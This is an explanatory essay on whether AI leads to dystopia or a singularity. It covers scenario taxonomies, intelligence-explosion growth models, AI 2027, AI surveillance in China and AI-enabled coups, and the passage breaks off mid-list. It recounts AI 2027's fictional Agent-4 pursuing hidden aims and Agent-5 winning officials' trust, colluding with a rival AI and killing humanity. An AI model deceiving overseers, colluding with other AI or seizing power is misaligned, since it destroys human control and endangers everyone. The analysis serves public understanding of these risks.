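# AI dystopia or singularity: the scenarios and the arguments over which is likelier

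## What is meant by an AI dystopia and by a singularity

People who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society disagree about how much will change and whether most people will be better off. *Five Worlds of AI*, published in April 2023 by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, put both disagreements into one diagram. They borrowed the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that mathematicians might be living in, depending on how hard some problems turn out to be to compute. Impagliazzo's worlds exclude one another because each rests on a mathematical conjecture that is already true or false. Aaronson and Barak described theirs as extreme cases that could mix or follow one another, and put no probabilities on them.

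The diagram is a decision tree. If progress in AI stalls, the outcome is AI-Fizzle. Otherwise, if civilisation remains recognisable, it is either Futurama, where AI has improved it, or AI-Dystopia, where AI has made it markedly worse. If civilisation is no longer recognisable, the good outcome is Singularia and the bad one is Paperclipalypse.

In AI-Fizzle, AI still has some effect. Aaronson and Barak compared it with nuclear power, which thrilled people at first but decades later had delivered little of what they hoped for. Better performance might require so much more data and computing that humans remain cheaper and more reliable for most jobs. In the discussion below the essay, Aaronson justified keeping this scenario by saying that AI might never get beyond recombining ideas already on the internet, and so never discover new science. That reason has since become less convincing. In *The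 Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) quoted Aaronson as no longer expecting that anyone would ever need him to prove a theorem.

Futurama is a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, and no larger. AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, people go on using it as a tool, and the harm it does comes mostly from human carelessness or malice. On balance poverty falls. AI-Dystopia starts from nearly the same technical assumptions. The machines can do about the same things in both worlds, and what differs is who gains from them and who can say no. Aaronson and Barak gave the dystopia four marks:

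- governments and companies watch people on a far greater scale;
- huge numbers of people lose their jobs while a tiny elite grows rich;
- existing inequalities and biases become entrenched;
- people lose the power to refuse or subvert orders, which had been a central tool against oppression.

Measuring what AI systems can do is therefore not enough to distinguish Futurama from AI-Dystopia. Striking technical results make AI-Fizzle less likely but leave the relative odds of the other two roughly unchanged, since those depend on ownership, law and politics. The fourth mark is a partial exception, because it requires machines good enough to replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse orders.

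In two of the tree's scenarios, Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI no longer needs human data, hardware or energy to grow stronger, and it improves itself at an increasing pace. Aaronson and Barak likened such systems to an alien civilisation. In Singularia the systems treat people as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse they are hostile or indifferent, and humanity dies out. The name alludes to a thought experiment about a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk, objected in a comment on the essay that the aim need not be single or simple. He argued that a system with thousands of desires is just as lethal if some of them call for unlimited resources and the outcome that best satisfies them together includes no living, happy humans.

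The scenario people expect matters in practice because different scenarios call for conflicting remedies. Against AI-Dystopia, Aaronson and Barak wanted antitrust and open-science rules to prevent a small group from controlling the technology. One reader replied that if self-improving AI is coming, the same rules would cause a catastrophic race among many developers. Aaronson agreed that different expectations can justify opposite regulations, and saw this as a reason to regulate slowly.

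### The word "singularity"

The mechanism behind the singularity is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, first used the term in print in a January 1983 magazine piece, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) combined the term with Good's mechanism. He argued that once greater-than-human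 intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up, including progress in making still more intelligent minds, and that past this point the models people use to foresee the future stop working.

By 2010, when the philosopher David Chalmers published *The Singularity*, the word "singularity" had at least three meanings. In the loose sense, it meant any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the sense Chalmers considered central, it meant Good's self-feeding process. In the strict sense, taken from mathematics and physics, it meant speed and intelligence going to infinity at a finite date.

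An argument of Yudkowsky's from 1996, which Chalmers quotes, shows how the strict version works on paper. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, and infinitely many doublings fit inside them. (Yudkowsky has since dropped the argument.) The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual general form. If A is the capability of AI, its growth follows

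dA/dt = kAʳ

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability feeds further progress. With r = 1, growth is exponential: fast, but finite at every date. With any r above 1, A passes every finite level before some fixed date. Yudkowsky's designers are the case r = 2, with one factor of A because each round of work multiplies the speed already reached and another because the workers themselves have sped up. Hardly anyone expects a real infinity. Chalmers points to physical limits, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in one. What they take seriously is that progress might follow such a curve for long enough to leave human ability far behind.

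The process could end well or badly for people. Vinge thought it might fill the universe with "benevolent gods", drive humanity extinct, or lead governments to decide that they no longer needed citizens, a remark he credited to the engineer Eric Drexler. Chalmers listed both an end to poverty and an end to the human race among the possibilities. Many enthusiasts use "singularity" only for the good outcome, and the name Singularia reflects that use, since it refers to the good outcome of a runaway. In the process sense, a singularity is a transformation driven by self-improving AI that leaves civilisation unrecognisable, whether the outcome is good or bad. Singularia and Paperclipalypse are both singularities in this sense. An AI dystopia is a future in which AI changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, civilisation remains recognisable, and life is markedly worse for most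 people.

When "singularity" is used loosely, its meaning can overlap with that of "dystopia". In 2023 Aaronson told a sceptical reader that agriculture and steam engines had been singularities because each created a world with new limits. By that standard, a dystopia that changed the world as much as industrialisation did would also be a singularity, and it would make no sense to ask which was likelier. In September 2026, in the passage that Tabarrok quotes, Aaronson wrote that "the Singularity has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed", and added that he still unloads the dishwasher. Two months later, as the Spanish blogger @Alvy (2026) reported in *Singulari-ya*, Aaronson found that the week's events looked and felt much as he had always imagined the beginning of the singularity. In both cases he was claiming that a process had begun. The transformation itself has yet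 to happen, since civilisation in late 2026 remains recognisable.

### Speed and value

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. LessWrong's *intelligence explosion*, a reference entry on the forum, distinguishes "hard" from "soft" takeoff by speed alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also considers visibility. It defines slow takeoff as continuous progress that outsiders can observe, even if it is faster than exponential, and fast takeoff as jumps too quick for them to keep up with. Duration is the clearer measure, since smooth progress can also be too quick to follow. There is no agreed cut-off between fast and slow. Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect the step from just above human level to far above it within years, but wrote "within decades" to be safe and noted that some people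 say days.

The public argument is mostly about how fast AI will advance. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an event, and he doubts that this is the right discussion to have. His doubt is reasonable, at least because we could know how fast AI will advance without knowing whether the result will be good.

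A fast takeoff can end in dystopia. The blogger Fernando Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, sorts futures by the conditions that lead to them. In one branch, AI becomes massively better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, it reliably follows its operators' intent, and only a few such systems exist. That branch ends in power concentration, even if no machine rebels. Speed makes this outcome easier to reach. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI) would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it likelier that the winner takes all. Whether to call the result a dystopia or a bad singularity depends on how much of society survives. Dystopia is the better word if there are still cities, money and police.

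Humanity may not survive even a slow change. Shahar Avin warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) that superintelligent systems with the wrong aims could make the planet uninhabitable for humans "gradually or rapidly". Smaller harms might also weaken a society for decades before some shock makes it collapse.

| | Better for most people | Worse for most, civilisation continues | Human extinction |
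|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Singularia: self-improving AI provides abundance (Aaronson and Barak) | A few people command the only superintelligent systems (Borretti) | Paperclipalypse: AI kills everyone before anyone notices the danger (Aaronson and Barak) |
| **Slow takeoff, or none** | Futurama: cheap expertise reduces poverty (Aaronson and Barak) | AI-Dystopia: mass surveillance and lost livelihoods (Aaronson and Barak) | Misaligned AI gradually makes the Earth uninhabitable (Avin) |

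Barak suggested the growth of world output as one measure of how much is changing. Forecasts of growth vary widely enough to make this measure informative. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios that range from an extra 7% of world output over ten years, a Goldman Sachs estimate, to growth of 30% or more a year, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought possible by the end of the decade. But it also includes Yudkowsky's expectation that growth stays at 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds, in which case the measure would not show the change until it was too late.

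### Objections to the five worlds

Replying to Aaronson and Barak, Daniel Paleka objected that they had sorted outcomes rather than the worlds that lead to them. Two worlds that differ in a single decision by one person might end in opposite boxes, and the distance between the boxes hides how similar the worlds were. He concluded that the scheme gives nobody anything to act on. That goes a little too far, since people could act on the advice on antitrust, but that advice assumes that concentrated ownership leads to dystopia, a causal claim that appears nowhere in the tree.

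Other writers have started from causes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by whether anyone intended it, and then by whether the intention lay with a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues for modelling futures as branching paths on which technology and social conflict shape each other, instead of as technical paths with social effects added afterwards. Such schemes can put similar outcomes in several places. Borretti has power concentration on a branch with superintelligence and a permanent underclass on a branch without it, and many people would call both dystopias. Anyone estimating the likelihood of a dystopia has to add the probabilities of such branches, so causes remain useful for estimating each probability and outcome categories for calculating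 the total.

Another reader, signing as jonathan, thought the worlds were better seen as stages. On this view, if AI keeps improving, humanity will spend some time in Futurama or AI-Dystopia before reaching Singularia or Paperclipalypse. Aaronson and Barak had allowed for such shifts. If one world can lead to another, a dystopia in 2040 is compatible with a singularity in 2070, so a probability for either means little without a date.

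The most obvious gap in the five worlds is mixed futures. A reader called Malcolm S. said the list lacked a world in which civilisation changes dramatically and fairly quickly, with good and bad so mixed that the verdict is a matter of opinion. He had in mind something like the society of copied human minds that the economist Robin Hanson studies in *The Age of Em*. Aaronson answered that the essay already allowed for disagreement, since some people could call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia, much as some now point to the billions whom modern civilisation has lifted out of poverty and others to the inequality that remains. Malcolm S. replied, correctly, that this covers only moderate change. He plotted the five worlds by the amount of change and its value, and pointed out that none of them fell where change is very large and its value is neither clearly good nor clearly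 bad.

AI could also transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unaffected. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, finds this somewhat more plausible than AI taking over the economy. AI-Fizzle is not divided into good and bad versions, though it easily could be. In the plateau scenario of CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, for example, stalled progress leads either to a slower, more trusted and widely shared technology or to cyberattacks and a collapse of trust.

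The four marks of AI-Dystopia also have gaps. They cover only dystopias that benefit someone, but one of Aaronson and Barak's readers described a dictator who dies without a successor while the automated police state keeps running, to nobody's benefit. Another reader distinguished authoritarian dystopia from an anarchic kind, in which fabricated text and images destroy all trust in institutions. Aaronson took the exchange as a sign of how politically loaded the category is. He suspected that people who fear an AI dystopia usually think the wrong people already hold too much power and that AI will give them more.

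The tree also doesn't show whether a bad outcome can be reversed, though an AI dystopia might last half a century or be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between recoverable disruption, irreversible collapse, extinction, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence and any means of regaining it.

### A test of "worse for most people"

If one future can carry both labels, the definition of dystopia needs a test, and averages will not do. Take a hundred people with incomes of 10 each. If ninety-nine of them fall to 8 and one rises to 1,000, average income goes up from 10 to almost 18 while nearly everyone is poorer. The test has to count people. A workable version compares their lives a generation after the change with lives just before it, on four points:

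- material living standards;
- a secure livelihood, whether from wages or from something else;
- freedom from surveillance and from punishment for dissent;
- a real share in choosing, refusing or removing whoever rules.

The future is a dystopia if more than half of all people have clearly lost on at least one point and gained on none, and AI is a main cause. It is not a dystopia if more than half have gained on at least one point and lost on none.

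Many futures would fall in between. One of Aaronson and Barak's readers imagined AI supplying free food and health care while people stopped learning anything difficult, and compared those people to pet dogs descended from wolves. Aaronson liked the idea and imagined an AI master who filled his food bowl and gave him quantum complexity problems of just the right difficulty. People in that position would be more comfortable but would have lost their say in how they are ruled. The loss arguably matters more, because people who cannot refuse or remove their rulers stay comfortable only as long as the rulers choose to provide for them. Someone who has just escaped hunger may reasonably value the comfort more, and no measurement will settle that disagreement.

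Whether people are worse off also depends on the baseline, which could be life before AI changed it or life in a world without AI. Only the first can be observed, but a population could be richer than its grandparents and still poorer than it would have been without AI. The answer depends too on whether "most people" means most people in one country or in the world. A country might prosper from AI while the countries that used to sell it their labour grow poorer, and its citizens could then truthfully report a good outcome within a wider dystopia.

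## The view that self-improving AI will outrun any dystopia

Someone who expects a singularity can accept that AI may bring mass surveillance or mass unemployment, but think that such a society would be short-lived, because the machines that made it possible would keep improving until they, or whoever commanded them, had changed the world beyond recognition. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it is evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (*Import AI 477*). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, are more cautious. They think years of AI progress could shrink into months or less, but they call the evidence preliminary. Their co-authors include Clark, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

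### The premises of Good's argument

Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an intelligence explosion only if people one day build such a machine and each machine can design a better successor.

I. J. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He argued that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

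One objection is that designing AI requires skills today's systems lack. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that recent gains are largest on tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, such as coding. Choosing which hypotheses to test and noticing that an approach has failed are different skills, and AI agents did badly at both when researchers gave them the questions behind unpublished papers. This is a good reason to doubt that current systems are about to take over AI research. It doesn't refute Good's argument, which is about ultraintelligent machines that would be able to tell which hypotheses are worth testing.

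The weaker claim is that each successor can design a better machine in turn. A better designer may still make a smaller improvement than its predecessor did if improvements get harder to find faster than designers get better at finding them. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on which happens faster, though Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow.

### A model of research that speeds itself up

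To compare them, researchers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given amount of computing can do, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. λ is the return to research effort, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. β is how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β, so growth keeps slowing if the number of human researchers stays constant.

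Automation changes L. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers on those chips, so L = CA. As Ord shows, putting this into Jones's equation gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = k · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If β is larger, every improvement lowers it. Suppose the first doubling of A takes one year:

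| λ − β | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years | never complete |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 20 years | never complete |

The 0.87 is 2 to the power −0.2. The doublings take 1 year, then 0.87, then 0.76 and so on, so the endless series takes 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, years in total. With a difference of −0.2, the tenth doubling takes three and a half years. Progress never stops, though, and a thousandfold gain in twenty years would be a large change even without an explosion.

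Estimates of the difference between λ and β tend to favour explosive growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from the paper by Chan and colleagues. If the first doubling took four and a half months, that difference of 0.39 would put infinity 19 months away. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. The value of λ is also high for models of this kind, which usually assume that it is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Historical data from three areas of AI research put the ratio of λ to β between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Chan paper. If such returns held up after full automation, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

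A more detailed model gives roughly even odds of an intelligence explosion. Jones's equation measures research labour in a single unit, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and to do them with less and less computing power. If the share grows too slowly, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If efficiency grows too slowly, a fixed stock of chips is spread ever more thinly over the automated tasks. Tadepalli fitted the model to recent progress and found an explosion in 49% of simulations. Efficiency is the likelier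 obstacle. Its estimated return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and a return below 1 rules out an explosion.

Tadepalli's model covers the computing that runs artificial researchers but not the computing they need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that, once experiments are counted, an explosion remains possible if extra research labour can readily substitute for computing. If it cannot, a million artificial researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing. Better software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas led to further ideas so fast that a constant number of human researchers would have caused one too, and there is little reason to believe that.

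### What physical limits change

Curves that reach infinity have misled people before. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has passed and the population is still finite, even though the curve had matched a long stretch of history.

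Ord gives one reason why AI progress would also depart from the curve. To reach infinity by a fixed date, AI systems would have to design, train and deploy a successor infinitely many times before that date, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero. But training a model or running an experiment always takes some time. If there is a minimum time per round, progress cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however much each round achieves. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may bring larger gains than the last.

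Such a minimum doubling time may take effect too late to keep the world familiar. In the example with a difference of +0.2 and a first doubling of one year, if no doubling can take less than a month, the process reaches that limit after 18 doublings, which take about seven years. By then the same chips do about 260,000 times as much research as at the start.

A low ceiling on A itself would keep the change small. Growth would then follow an S-curve, with the explosion as its steep middle part. Nobody knows whether AI software has 18 doublings left or five. Ord calls what the model describes a "labour explosion", because it produces more artificial researchers of roughly human quality, not more intelligent machines. Ord considers this something of a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

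### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

The best-known account of how an intelligence explosion might unfold is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. Part of its authority comes from his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's own blog Astral Codex Ten, describes that forecast as good enough to pass for a slightly garbled history. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) judge that Kokotajlo's technical predictions were "eerily accurate" but that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the social errors, which matter here because whether a dystopia would last is a question about society.

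In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal one of its models, which turns the work into a race between states. By spring OpenBrain has a system that codes better than any human, and it runs hundreds of thousands of copies. By September a successor, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. The staff can no longer follow its work, and they find signs that it is misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and plans to build the next system to serve those aims. In October someone leaks this to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

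The story splits at that decision. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of politicians and generals and takes over a growing share of the economy and the armed forces. It strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which the humans on both sides take for a peace settlement. In 2030, when robots can run industry without people, the AI kills humanity with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Wennerberg (2026) quotes this passage in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

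In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside researchers. They build systems whose reasoning people can read, and develop these into a superintelligence that obeys the committee. It outmanoeuvres China's misaligned AI and bargains with it, and a period of great wealth follows. Both endings are singularities, and in each, human misrule lasts only months. It is that brief because the authors assumed fast AI progress, so the story illustrates the claim that dystopia is a passing stage but adds no evidence for it.

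The forecast dates first moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

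The largest shift came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of the superhuman researcher before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of an estimate by the evaluation group METR of how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. A speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their own model.

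The forecast has moved by years in both directions within twelve months, so the exact year it gives deserves little trust. The latest version has some support from several simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further speed-up from automation and still put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion may still want to delay it. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in frontier development because they think companies are not on track to align a superintelligent system. According to Wennerberg, the plan they favour delays superintelligence until about 2040, and they consider it unrealistic never to build it. Wennerberg distrusts their claim that superintelligence is inevitable. That claim matters to the view that self-improving AI will outrun any dystopia, because a society that could stop development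 would also have time to repair a dystopia or get stuck in one.

### The good branch

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a good outcome in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

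The essay's central estimate is that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The results it lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan. In the best case, poor countries' economies might grow by 20% a year.

Amodei dismissed the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days. He argued that cell growth, experiments and clinical trials take time, some data do not exist yet, and laws and habits slow change. Intelligence can eventually work around many of these obstacles, but not at once. In this report's terms, the outcome he describes lies between Futurama and Singularia. People would live much longer and do different work, but they would probably still recognise their society.

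The essay is less hopeful about politics than about medicine. Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy, as it does health, and warned that it could give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance. The good outcome therefore depends on who is ahead when powerful systems arrive. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a decisive lead in AI and then offer others a share of the benefits in return for cooperation.

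### Could people run a lasting dystopia?

On this view, a modern tyranny that wants to do without loyal soldiers and officials needs AI that can replace them. AI that capable can probably also do much of the work of AI research. Rulers with rivals have a strong reason to use it that way, because a state whose AI stops improving risks defeat by one whose AI keeps improving. After enough rounds of improvement, the rulers depend on machines far more capable than they are, and they cannot check the machines' advice or engineering.

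The old order of informers, police and poverty ends whether or not those machines pursue the aims the rulers intended. If they don't, the rulers lose control, as in the "race" ending, and whatever comes next is no longer a human-run dystopia. If they do, someone has solved alignment, and systems that powerful could make everyone rich at almost no cost to the people in charge.

The first half of this dilemma is persuasive. A dictator is no better than an elected government at supervising an AI far more capable than humans, and may be worse if the dictator's staff are afraid to report bad news.

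The second half of the argument is incomplete because an AI that reliably does what its operators intend will do so whoever the operators are. A tyrant could use it to find every dissenter and to run an army that never mutinies. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the aligned superintelligence answers to a small committee, and the world turns out well because the committee's members choose to share. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, warn that a decisive lead in AI could severely erode checks and balances within and between states. If goods were cheap and abundant, a tyrant might feed the population but would have no added reason to let people speak freely or choose their rulers.

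A defender can reply that a truly aligned AI serves humanity rather than its owner and would refuse such orders. That AI would threaten tyrants, but a tyrant who knew this would have good reason to train a different one, and a method for giving an AI good aims would presumably work for bad ones too.

Rulers could also stop improving their AI while they can still supervise it, an option the dilemma leaves out. Stopping is dangerous when rival powers are competing, so the claim that dystopia must give way to something else is strongest in that case. The claim is weakest for a single world government, or for a few regimes that trust one another enough to keep an agreement, because they would have no rival to fear and would know that the next generation of machines might remove them.

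How long a dystopia could last before self-improving AI outran it depends on the growth model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. A human-run dystopia would then hardly have time to form. But if λ − β is −0.2 and the first doubling takes five years, ten doublings take a century, and several generations could live and die under a transitional regime.

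Even a short interlude could determine what kind of singularity follows. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) count concentrated power and locked-in values among the challenges that an explosion brings. They ask which challenges people could leave for an aligned superintelligence to solve later, and one difficulty they consider is that the chance to act on some of them ends early. This is probably true of who controls the AI, because if a small group already commands the leading systems when the explosion begins, its members get to choose the aims that the superintelligence will serve.

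## The view that AI will let a few people rule without the many

A small group could command powerful AI long before any intelligence explosion, and some people think this alone could produce a dystopia. Their argument starts from the philosopher David Hume's observation in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, so even a tyrant has to keep the good opinion of the men who carry the weapons. Rulers need soldiers to fire, police to make arrests, officials to keep files and informers to report, and any of these people can refuse, stall or warn the victims. If AI can do this work, rulers no longer need their consent.

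People who refused orders have stopped some seizures of power. In August 1991 a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in anyway. People are therefore safest when a ruler has to persuade or replace many of the people who carry out orders.

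Suppose a plot fails if any participant refuses or leaks, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that everyone goes along is 90% with ten people, 37% with a hundred, and about one in 23,000 with a thousand. Real plots can survive some refusals, as Xu's case shows, and people who see others refuse are more likely to refuse too. Still, a plot that needs ten people and a lot of software is much more likely to succeed than one that needs a thousand people.

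### How AI could replace a ruler's helpers

The first step is cheap analysis of what everyone says. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and some 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or one staff member or informer for every 60 inhabitants. Language models can do much of the reading that such surveillance requires. By 2025, small models were available for ten cents per million tokens (fragments of words). At that price, if each of those 16 million people sent and received 10,000 words a day, reading everything would cost about $21,000 a day, or less than $8 million a year.

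Cheap AI surveillance still makes mistakes. In a country of 16 million, if one person in ten thousand is organising resistance and the software wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 160,000 innocent people alongside 1,600 organisers. Courts that require evidence would throw out most of those cases. A tyranny could recheck the cases with a better model, or accept that it will frighten many innocent people.

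The second step is automated enforcement. Software can freeze a bank account, cancel a travel permit or block a phone without an officer going anywhere. Arresting people and shooting at crowds still takes humans, or robots that work reliably among them, and this is where the technology falls furthest short of what the argument requires.

Rulers also depend on staff, because much of government consists of drafting orders, approving payments and keeping records. AI agents can increasingly do this work. Officials might refuse an order because they have relatives among the protesters or fear a later trial, but an agent configured to obey one leader would have neither reason to refuse.

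Finally, AI could reduce the number of people whose support a ruler needs. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors call these people the "winning coalition". A ruler with 1,000 units to spend can give 100 to each of ten supporters, but only one to each of a thousand. A ruler with a larger coalition therefore gets better value from roads, schools and courts, which benefit everyone at once. With AI, the coalition could shrink to those who control the computers and the weapons, and everyone else would lose even more leverage if rulers no longer needed their labour.

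Partial automation may be enough. A ruler who needs half as many police can keep the more loyal half.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best-known measurement of the first step uses data from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies.

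Police buy more AI where there has been unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. A rise of one standard deviation in local unrest led to about 0.2 standard deviations more AI purchases in the next quarter. The economists therefore used the weather, because some combinations of conditions such as rain, thunder and visibility make a local protest more likely, especially on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country. They tested whether such weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI than in those that had bought less.

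Each additional standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter. The estimate is imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the baseline model, but at the 5% level once the model allows for population. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no such effect, which suggests that the bottleneck had been analysing the pictures. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not measurably reduce the effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local government.

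Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI and assigned more of the recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the most direct evidence that AI replaces some of the people who might refuse an order. Within two years of a first contract with a police force that had recently faced unrest, AI companies produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore funded better AI, which made further repression easier.

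The study covers one country and an early technology, and the researchers do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their measure of unrest depends on news reports from a country that censors them, although Radio Free Asia's counts gave similar results. Facial recognition also seems to make protest harder but not impossible. In November 2022, after the study's data end, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

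*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. This is a correlation, and such governments may have been becoming more repressive anyway.

A regime could use facial recognition for decades without starting an intelligence explosion, because facial recognition cannot do AI research. The argument that any AI able to support a tyranny would soon become too capable for the regime to control therefore doesn't apply to facial recognition.

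### AI-enabled coups

Replacing soldiers and senior officials would take far more capable systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, consider AI that surpasses human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyber operations. They argue that such systems could let a few people, or even one, take over a state, including an established democracy. They name three risk factors:

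- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state, general or company chief could replace staff with AI systems that answer to that person instead of to the law or the institution.
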